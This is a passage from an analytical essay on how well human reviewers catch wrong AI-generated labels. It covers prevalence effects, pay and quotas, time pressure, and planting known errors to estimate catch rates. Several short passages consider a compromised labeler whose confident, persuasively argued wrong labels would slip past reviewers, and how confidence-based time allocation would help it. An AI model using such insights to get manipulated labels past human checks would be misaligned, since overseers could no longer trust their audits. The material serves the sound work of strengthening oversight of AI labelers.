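At 50% prevalence the logarithm is 0, so t = 1 and the catch rate is Φ(1), or 84%. At 10% the logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so t = 2.10 and the catch rate is Φ(−0.10), or 46%. At 1% the logarithm of 99 is 4.60, so t = 3.30 and the catch rate is Φ(−1.30), or 10%.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of labels flagged |
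|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row and is never tired. The stricter threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. In 1,000 labels of which 100 are wrong, a reviewer using it would make about 70 mistakes (54 missed errors and 16 false alarms), while one who kept the threshold at 1 would make about 159, most of them false alarms. But the stricter threshold is wrong for an audit meant to find errors, because the reviewer misses more than half of them.

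It also makes a good labeler look better than it is. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the flagged share falls from 6.2% to 0.15%, so a developer who treats flags as errors will see a fortyfold improvement when the real one is tenfold. The correction formula given earlier works only with the catch and false-alarm rates that apply at the batch's error rate. Using the rates from the 10% row for the 1% batch gives (0.0015 − 0.018)/(0.46 − 0.018), an impossible error rate of about −4%.

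Real people probably adjust to prevalence less than this ideal reviewer does. Someone with d′ = 3 who minimized total mistakes would miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 22% at 10%, and 51% at 1%. Wolfe and colleagues' participants also missed 7% at 50% prevalence, but only 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

A low catch rate alone doesn't reveal whether a reviewer has become stricter or less able to tell right labels from wrong ones, but the false-alarm rate helps to distinguish them. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

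d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

A reviewer who catches 46% of errors and flags 1.8% of correct labels has a d′ of 2 and is merely cautious. Another who catches 46% of errors but flags 16% of correct labels has a d′ of about 0.9 and is much worse at telling errors from correct labels, perhaps because of fatigue. However, a reviewer who stops reading for part of the session flags nothing during that time, which lowers both rates and can look like caution.

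### Tests closer to label review

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow, too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in daily practice than in that session. Some of the gap could be because radiologists read differently when they know they are in a study.

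Reviewers of labels may be less affected by rarity than people in the laboratory, because they seldom learn whether their judgments were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold was larger when people received feedback after every answer. In studies of road hazards, cancerous blood cells and unfamiliar faces, low prevalence made people less willing to report a target only when they had such feedback. People learn how rare targets are when they are repeatedly told that they were right to report nothing. The hospital result suggests that professionals can also learn this in other ways, and telling reviewers that a labeler is 99% accurate might have the same effect.

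Without feedback, people sometimes become less cautious about flagging items. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported that when clearly unethical research proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. Text moderation is a similar task. If a chatbot's worst answers disappeared from the data, reviewers might start calling milder ones harmful, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

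The GPT-4o fact-checking experiment described earlier is closer to reviewing AI labels, since its participants made less effort when the AI was confident and therefore rarely wrong. According to a research grant listed on Grantome, AI tools have been less effective for clinicians than theory predicts. The grant proposes to test the hypothesis that low prevalence is partly responsible. None of these experiments had people check an AI's labels while varying only how often the labels were wrong.

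Beck and colleagues found that early errors made no meaningful difference, but their ten-item task was too short to settle the question. It took about nine minutes, less than half the time complacency took to appear in the flight simulator. Ten items are also too few for people to learn that errors are rare. If one label in 20 is wrong, about 60% of ten-item tasks will contain no errors, and a reviewer could work for an hour before having much idea of how accurate the labeler is.

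Blind relabeling avoids part of the problem because the reviewer is no longer looking for rare errors. But some categories can still be rare. If only one chatbot answer in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who labels answers blind may miss harmful ones for the same reason Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed tools.

### Breaks, rotation and rewards

Good evidence supports breaks as a remedy for declining attention. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins in which people watched a similar clock while responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up about a tenth of the working time. Since the decline is usually complete within 35 minutes, sessions of an hour or two would be too long to prevent it. Breaks are less likely to solve the problem of errors being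 rare, because rested reviewers still know that most labels are right.

Rotating reviewers between tasks has less direct support. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between doing a task by hand for ten minutes and supervising software that did it. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual work. Reviewers could probably alternate between checking labels and making their own without doing either worse, but the experiment didn't test whether this would help them catch more errors. Alternating reliability kept people alert in the simulator, but no one has shown that mixing batches from good and bad labelers would do the same for reviewers.

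More direct remedies for the shifted threshold have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, with no feedback in between. It also increased false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts for a looser threshold.

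Training can have a similar effect. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practice with frequent signals do better later, even when signals are rare. A developer could therefore train reviewers on batches with many errors, or send them mostly labels that are likely to be wrong. If the developer records how likely each label was to be selected, they can still weight the results to estimate the error rate of the full dataset.

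Planting known errors also makes errors more common, but it may only help reviewers catch errors of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets with feedback helped people find rare letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted.

Another approach is to make a missed error cost the reviewer more than a false alarm. If it costs v times as much, the best threshold for the reviewer in the example becomes

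t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − e)/(ve)).

At 1% prevalence, a v of 10 would raise the catch rate from 10% to 44%. In 1,000 labels, the reviewer would catch about four of the ten errors and raise about 16 false alarms. Returning to a catch rate of 84% would require a v of 99 and produce about 157 false alarms. That many false alarms could be acceptable if a second person can quickly check each flag, but not if every flag automatically reverses a label.

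People respond to such incentives, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, but that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. A developer also needs some labels with known correct answers, because it can penalize only the misses it knows about.

False feedback can also shift people's threshold for reporting. In a mammogram experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed, and the participants then reported cancer too readily. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from false feedback. But reviewers who found out about the deception might stop trusting genuine feedback.

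Developers could ask reviewers to rate how likely each label is to be wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of relying on each reviewer's threshold for rejecting it. Psychologists have long used confidence ratings to measure sensitivity separately from caution. A reviewer who would never press "reject" on a slightly suspicious label might still give it a 2, and the developer could send every label rated 2 or higher to someone else. Ratings only help with items the reviewer has read in full, since a reviewer who stops halfway through an answer will give it a 1 if the only error is in the second half.

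## Evidence on time pressure, quotas and pay per item

Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per item can make more money by approving labels without reading the items. Suppose a developer pays $0.10 an item and one label in ten is wrong. A careful reviewer takes 20 seconds to read an item and approve its label, or 60 seconds if the label needs correcting. That averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 seconds, so the reviewer finishes 150 items an hour and earns $15. A reviewer who spends 5 seconds approving each label without reading the item finishes 720 items an hour and earns $72.

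Reviewers who read the items are also tempted, though less strongly, to approve labels they suspect are wrong, because correcting a label takes another 40 seconds and earns no extra pay.

### When careful work pays

A developer can make careless approval less profitable by checking a share s of the labels and deducting a penalty P for each wrong one that the reviewer approved. A reviewer who approves everything then earns, per hour,

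720 × (0.10 − 0.1 × sP) = 72 − 72sP.

A careful reviewer who makes no mistakes still earns $15 an hour under the penalty, so being careful earns more than being careless only if sP, the share of labels the developer checks times the penalty for each error found, is more than about $0.79. The penalty must therefore be about eight times the pay for an item if the developer checks every label, and almost $16, more than the careful reviewer earns in an hour, if the developer checks 5% of them. Refusing to pay for wrongly approved items is far too weak a penalty, because the careless reviewer would earn $64.80 an hour even if the developer found every error.

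The problem is worse when the labeler is more accurate. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the careful reviewer earns $17.65 an hour, and sP has to be more than $7.55. If 5% of labels are checked, the penalty for each missed error has to be more than about $151.

Large penalties also hurt honest reviewers, who miss errors too. A reviewer who reads everything but catches only 60% of the errors would earn about $16 an hour before penalties. If the penalty were large enough that approving everything paid no more than this reviewer's work, both would earn less than $11 an hour.

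Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but a quota can bring the pressure back. A quota of 200 items an hour allows 18 seconds per item, when careful work takes 24. A reviewer could meet it by reading 68% of the items and approving the rest in 5 seconds each, a copying rate of 0.32. At 300 items an hour, the copying rate would be 0.63, and a reviewer who would otherwise catch every error would catch 37%. Reviewers might instead read everything faster, and the effect would then depend on how people treat a machine's answer when they are short of time.

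### Deadlines and wrong advice

More time can help people reject wrong advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class, based on ten facts such as their absences and past failures. The crowdworkers first practiced on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The researchers had reversed two correct predictions in each block. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

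The extra time seems to have helped only where participants knew enough to doubt the AI. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the other 28 predictions included seven genuine mistakes by the AI. Participants rejected only about 10% of those 28 at every time limit, so they must have missed most of these mistakes.

Rastogi and colleagues interpret the result as a reduction in anchoring, but the experiment had no group that worked without AI. Some participants might have misjudged the same students in 10 seconds without seeing any prediction. The trend was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points more rejections per extra second.

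In a second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of allocating the time, but people who also saw the AI's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong answers when that confidence was low. Giving reviewers more time when the AI is unsure could be a sensible way to correct ordinary mistakes. However, it would help an attacker whose compromised labeler was confident about the manipulated labels, because reviewers would spend the least time on them.

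A larger experiment found that a timer made people accept more bad advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 crowdworkers to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero, but they could continue after that.

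| When the AI's advice appeared | Wrong or second-best advice accepted, no timer | Same, with timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After the person's own first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

The accuracy scores include half credit for choosing the second-best medicine. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, people rejected 59% of the bad advice without the timer and 41% with it. The timer lowered accuracy by only three points because the advice was usually good.

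People who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten, but personality questionnaires were poor predictors of who they would be.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with and without the timer in alternating five-minute blocks. When advice came with the puzzle, they accepted 51% of the bad advice without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked against the timer tended to keep up their pace after it disappeared, which may have hidden some of its effect. If label reviewers do the same, suspending a quota during an audit won't immediately make them more careful.

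### Cases in which pressure did not increase deference

Time pressure has a different effect when people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and could then revise after seeing an AI's answer. Giving them less time for the first answer didn't consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on it less.

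*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) found a similar difference when people inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When an automated system gave advice before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance as much as it did for people working without the system. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance only for people working without the system. In both experiments, people and the system together mostly did worse than the system alone.

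One explanation is that hurried people keep whatever answer is already there because that is quickest. They would accept the machine's answer if it came first, but keep their own if they had already given one. This would also fit *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, in which people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were short of time. A deadline will therefore probably make reviewers defer more to the AI's label when they see it before choosing their own.

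Among medical experts, the measured effect of time pressure on deference depends on how the researchers measured deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Experts replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it.

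The researchers also measured how far the experts had moved toward the AI's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

Someone who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40%, and settled on 30% would score 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Errors in the 19 cases were also larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19 points without it, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

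People's estimates vary even when nobody advises them, so an expert who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would still have a reliance score above zero. Without a group that made both estimates alone, we can't tell how much of the 0.48 came from the AI.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that what appear to be the same 28 experts relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. Time pressure from the countdown increased reliance overall but seemed to weaken this bias.

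A countdown also differs from the pressure of a normal working day. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the first report on the countdown experiment, that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of cases they have to finish. Reviewers with an hourly quota can likewise choose which items to rush. They could spend less time on easy items and more on hard ones, or skip the long items where errors are hardest to see.

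### Paying for accuracy

Developers who pay per item can add a bonus for good work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, conclude from experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk that such bonuses help only on "effort-responsive" tasks, where people who try harder produce better work. On those tasks, the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard they had to meet to earn it mattered less.

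When Beck and colleagues had people check emissions figures, the time workers spent on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy (less than 0.04). This may explain why a bonus made no difference. Effort may still have helped a little, since slower workers were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Ho and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk expected employers to reject very poor work. Even workers without a bonus therefore had some financial reason to be careful, so comparing them with bonus workers doesn't show how people would behave if quality had no effect on their pay.

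Some forms of payment improve accuracy more than others. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared many ways of motivating crowdworkers to analyze content. *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, by Horton and Shaw, lists schemes including appeals to do the right thing, a warning that someone would review the answers, rewards for accuracy, and bets on one's own accuracy. Most had weak effects. The two most effective were the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a payment rule that makes people consider how others will answer, and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), which quotes the researchers' summary. Each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08.

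Penalizing reviewers for disagreeing with their colleagues could backfire when they check an AI's labels. Working out the right answer is a good way to match colleagues when nobody sees a suggested answer, but when everyone sees the same AI label, approving it is easier. The only reviewer who notices that the label is wrong is then penalized for disagreeing.

Changes in a worker's pay can matter more than its current level. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither the quality of the work nor the effort workers put in. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A developer who starts with a generous bonus and cuts it later could therefore get worse reviews than one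 who pays the smaller amount throughout.

### Quotas and pressure in real annotation work

No published experiment seems to have varied reviewers' quotas or pay per item and counted how many wrong AI labels they approved. The US health-statistics office recorded fewer coding errors in the year it paid awards for high output than in the following year, but it had also changed its method of checking. Most of what we know about pressure in today's annotation work comes from workers' own accounts.

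In September 2025, the *Guardian* reported on people who rated the answers of Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. Workers said their time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and that in this time they had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and agree on an answer, and one worker said the more domineering rater would get the other to give in. Google replied that the ratings are one of many sources of information and don't directly affect its models.

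These accounts come from people who chose to speak to a reporter, so they don't show how common such conditions are. No one measured whether the raters missed more errors after the time limit changed. Most people can read a 500-word response in about two minutes, so a 15-minute limit leaves time for reading, but not for checking 20 factual claims at a minute each. If such limits do harm, it is probably by making raters skip fact-checking.

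Academic fieldwork also describes pressure from clients and managers. For a study published in 2020, Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang visited annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria to interview people. They found that clients decided what the labels should mean and managers passed those decisions down, which left annotators little room to apply their own judgment. Interviews like these can explain why a reviewer might hesitate to challenge a label, but they can't be used to estimate how many wrong labels reviewers approve as a result.

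It is harder to know how often reviewers lose work for disagreeing too much or working too slowly, because companies seldom publish such records. But the fear of losing work could be enough to change how reviewers behave. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer who minimized total mistakes caught 46% of errors when one label in ten was wrong. If the reviewer believed that rejecting a correct label would hurt them three times as much as missing an error, their best threshold for rejecting labels would rise, and they would catch 26% of errors.

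### Reviewers who ask an AI model

Pay per item also gives reviewers a reason to have a chatbot do the work. At 10 cents an item, a reviewer who takes 10 seconds to paste each item into a chatbot and enter its answer can finish 360 items an hour and earn $36.

A penalty large enough to stop blanket approval might not stop this. Suppose the chatbot catches half of the errors. At an expected penalty of $0.79 per wrong approval, the reviewer who uses it would earn

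360 × (0.10 − 0.05 × 0.79) = $21.78 an hour,

compared with about $15 for both the careful reviewer and the one who approves everything.

Many crowdworkers have used AI models for writing tasks. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognized AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up on another platform, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% had. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

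More recently, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. Participants may underreport this if they fear losing pay.

None of these figures measures how many people use AI to check labels. A reviewer who only has to click "harmful" or "harmless" can still use a chatbot to avoid reading a long answer, though it saves no typing. Programs that detect AI-written text can't catch this, because the reviewer submits only a click.

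Blind relabeling offers little protection if reviewers can use a model to reproduce the machine's answers. Suppose blind reviewers catch 80% of errors when they judge items themselves, but get a third of their labels from the model that made the original ones. If that model repeats 90% of its mistakes, the overall catch rate falls to ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 10%, or about 57%. A different model might repeat fewer of the mistakes, but *Beyond Consensus* found that different models can miss the same errors. The developer would count the matching answers as agreement between a person and a machine, although no person had judged those items.

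## Planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch

A developer needs to know what share of wrong labels reviewers miss in order to correct an audit's error rate or penalize careless approvals fairly. One way to estimate this is to mix seeded errors, which are labels the developer knows are wrong, into the labels under review. The share of seeded errors that reviewers flag estimates their catch rate.

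### From planted errors to an estimate

The developer first chooses which kinds of error to test, such as harmful answers labeled harmless or summaries scored too high. For each kind, they take items that experts have already labeled correctly and replace the correct label with a wrong one. They mix these with ordinary labeled items without telling reviewers which are which, record every flag, and count the planted errors that reviewers flagged, by error type and by reviewer.

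Suppose reviewers check 2,000 AI labels with 50 seeded errors mixed in, and flag 35 of the 50. Their measured catch rate p is 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how uncertain this is. With n seeds and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 56% and 81%.

The reviewers also flag some of the 2,000 ordinary labels, and a second person confirms that 140 of these are wrong. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, then

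real errors = real errors found / catch rate = 140/0.70 = 200,

so 60 remain. The two ends of the interval give totals of about 173 and 249, so anywhere from 33 to 109 errors may remain. (The full uncertainty is slightly larger, because reviewers with a 70% catch rate won't find exactly 140 of 200 errors every time.) With 200 seeds and the same catch rate, the totals would run from about 184 to 221.

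Planting more errors doesn't correct the estimate if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, the 140 they found imply a total of 280, so 140 remain instead of 60. That is outside the interval, which accounts only for chance.

### Seeded errors in software

The practice of planting known errors comes from software testing. According to the magazine article *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972 that one member of a test team insert a known number of faults into a program and that the others find as many as they can. In a worked exercise from the teaching note *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 original ones, which implies 300 original faults. The program then still contains 81 original faults and 27 seeded ones.

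*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind the method. The researchers took 17 programs written independently for the same task and made 408 versions of them, each with one seeded error. They measured how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed.

Both the seeded errors and the programs' original errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supports the idea that the two groups are about equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, so a few seeds of each type could easily misrepresent that type.

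A seeded error occasionally corrected an original one. The same can happen if a developer makes seeds by reversing the AI's binary labels without checking them. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, five of 50 reversed labels will be right. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors and flag 5% of right labels would then appear to catch only 63.5%. Developers therefore need to settle the right answers before making seeds.

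### Master sets and gold questions

Lyberg describes several uses for master sets, the items with known codes that statistical offices used to test coders. An office could find out which coders were ready for real work, notice when an experienced coder was getting worse, or discover that a category was badly defined. Statistics Sweden built a master set for its 1970 census to help prevent errors, but found it worked best for teaching. Coders practiced on it for two weeks before starting on the census.

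Choosing the items was difficult. They could come from the current survey, a pilot or an earlier survey. Lyberg thought an earlier survey was the most practical source, but wrote that items from it couldn't be used to control the current production process. Developers who reuse old AI labels face a similar problem, because a new labeler may not make the same mistakes as the old one.

Crowdsourcing requesters do the same with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. A requester might drop anyone who scores below 70% on them and discard that person's labels. But inaccurate workers can often pass a short test. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven of ten questions right, and workers at this level who pass will average 76% on the test. The requester therefore needs fresh questions to measure the remaining workers'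 accuracy.

An ordinary gold question tests whether reviewers can find the right answer on their own, while a seeded error tests whether they reject a wrong answer they have been shown. A reviewer who gets 90% of gold questions right but copies half of the labels they see will catch 45% of seeded errors. In blind relabeling the two tests are the same, because the reviewer sees no label either way.

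Workers can learn to recognize gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that workers who share information can exploit the small size of most gold sets. For example, suppose 100 workers each answer 90 ordinary questions and 10 gold ones, drawn from 3,000 ordinary questions and a gold set of 50. Each ordinary question reaches three workers on average, but each gold question reaches 20. Workers who compare their questions can pick out the ones that recur most often, answer those carefully and rush the rest.

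Some requesters let workers see which questions are gold. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports experiments on tasks such as marking objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and regularly during the job kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. Visible tests can therefore improve the work, but scores on them don't show how carefully people answer the questions they know nobody will check.

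### Projected threats in airport screening

Airports have used seeded errors on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. The machine records whether the security screener reports the item.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed four years of these records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They compared the records with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the real items. They found a higher share of the projected threats, with an average that rose to around 90% over the four years.

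An 11-point gap can greatly change an estimate of the remaining errors. If reviewers find 140 real errors and a developer believes that they catch 90%, the developer will conclude that about 16 remain. If they actually catch 79%, about 37 remain. The covert tests were also planted, so even they don't measure what share of real smugglers' weapons the screeners would find.

The projected threats were more useful for identifying which screeners did well. A screener whose hit rate on these threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Developers may also be able to use planted errors to compare reviewers, or to notice that one is getting worse, even when reviewers catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones.

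Comparing individuals takes a lot of seeds, though. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. It took about 100 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7 and several hundred to reach 0.9. If r is the reliability with a given number of seeds, then with k times as many it becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

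If 100 seeds give a reliability of 0.7, 200 seeds give 0.82, but 10 give only 0.19. If five reviewers split the 50 seeds in the earlier example, with 10 each, and differed about as much as the screeners did, most of the differences between their scores would be due to luck. As the screeners' average hit rate rose, their scores became more alike, and by the last half-year it took 189 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

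Some projected threats look fake, which may be one reason for the gap between projected threats and covert tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from their own airport. They judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

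These flaws seem to have made only a small difference to detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

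Differences in difficulty probably explain more of the gap. In Buser and colleagues' analysis, the odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. At that ratio, a screener who found 90% of the items in the simplest tests would find about 52% in the most complex. The airport's staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the results, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, seeds that look completely genuine can give a misleading catch rate if they are easier to find than the real errors.

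### Careless and deliberate errors

An overall catch rate can also hide large differences between types of error. With the emissions figures, workers caught most misspelled numbers but few violations of the definitions. Suppose 30 of the 50 seeds in the first example were careless mistakes and 20 were plausible ones, and the 140 real errors found included both kinds.

| | Seeds caught | Catch rate | Real errors found | Estimated total |
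|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 29 of 30 | 97% | 87 | 90 |
| Plausible | 6 of 20 | 30% | 53 | 177 |
| Both together | 35 of 50 | 70% | 140 | 200 |

Adding the separate estimates gives 267 errors instead of 200, so about 127 remain, nearly all of them plausible. This estimate is less biased but much less certain. The interval for 6 out of 20 runs from about 15% to 52%, so the number of plausible errors could be from about 100 to 360.

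The developer may have no examples of a compromised labeler's errors to copy. A colleague can play the attacker and write wrong labels with persuasive rationales, but the resulting catch rate applies only to attacks like the ones the colleague thought of. The rate can also be too low to be useful. If reviewers catch none of 20 such planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from close to zero to as high as 16%. At a catch rate of 5%, reviewers checking a batch with ten manipulated labels would have a 60% chance of missing them all, so finding none would hardly reassure the developer.

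### Seeds that change the catch rate

Adding seeds makes errors more common, which can itself raise the catch rate. The ideal reviewer from the signal detection example catches 10% of errors when one label in 100 is wrong and 46% when one in ten is. If the developer adds 100 seeds to a batch of 1,000 labels that contains 10 errors, the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 10%. The reviewer then catches 46% of both the seeds and the real errors, so the catch rate estimated from the seeds is right for this batch.

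The estimate will be wrong if the developer then stops planting seeds but keeps using the 46% catch rate. In the next batch of 1,000, the reviewer will catch about one of the ten errors. Dividing by 0.46 gives an estimate of about two errors, so the labeler seems to make a fifth as many errors as before, even though it hasn't changed. Real reviewers probably adjust less than this. The developer can avoid the problem by using the same share of seeds in every batch.

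Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never see a target. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of images contained a fake threat, and screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. So errors can be planted "unannounced" without hiding the practice, as long as reviewers can't tell which items are seeds.

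Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. When screeners report a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether it was a projected threat. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the machine shows that nothing was projected. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a suspicious label was not a seed could withdraw a correct objection. Giving reviewers their results at the end of a batch would avoid this.

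### Planted errors in recent tests of AI reviewers

No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted wrong labels among the AI labels that its human reviewers checked. The closest examples are experiments such as those with the emissions figures and the reversed predictions about students. Audits more often use blind relabeling. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models assess their own abilities, one of the researchers relabeled 420 items without seeing the automated scores. The researcher's labels differed from the automated ones on 42 items, 40 of them because software had misread a model's response.

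Researchers have lately planted errors mainly to test AI reviewers, but the difficulties they met also apply to testing people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers drew up 62 categories of error in psychology papers and inserted 100 errors, ten per paper. The first set was so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to catch, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated. An AI labeler's rationale can also mislead by leaving something out, so a test that plants only false statements would not measure how often reviewers catch omissions.

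Planted errors can also contradict other parts of the text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes changing a "2.25× speed-up" in a paper's abstract to 2.5× while leaving the original figure in the results. A reviewer can find that error by comparing the two passages, without understanding the research. But when an AI labeler misunderstands a text, its label and rationale may be fully consistent with each other.

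Removing unsuitable planted errors changes which errors the test represents. *FLAWS* (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered out the invalid and overly easy ones. Some types of error lost more examples than others, which changed the mix. A developer who filters planted errors this way should calculate a catch rate for each type rather than rely on the overall average.

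Planted errors made by a single change shouldn't count as many separate tests. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts that people had extracted from ten sources, and asked a language model to check it. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells that were wrong because the researchers had swapped columns and rows, and cited page numbers to support them. But a reviewer who noticed one swapped cell would probably notice the others, so the 40 cells provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated errors would.

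### Designing seeds for a labeling audit

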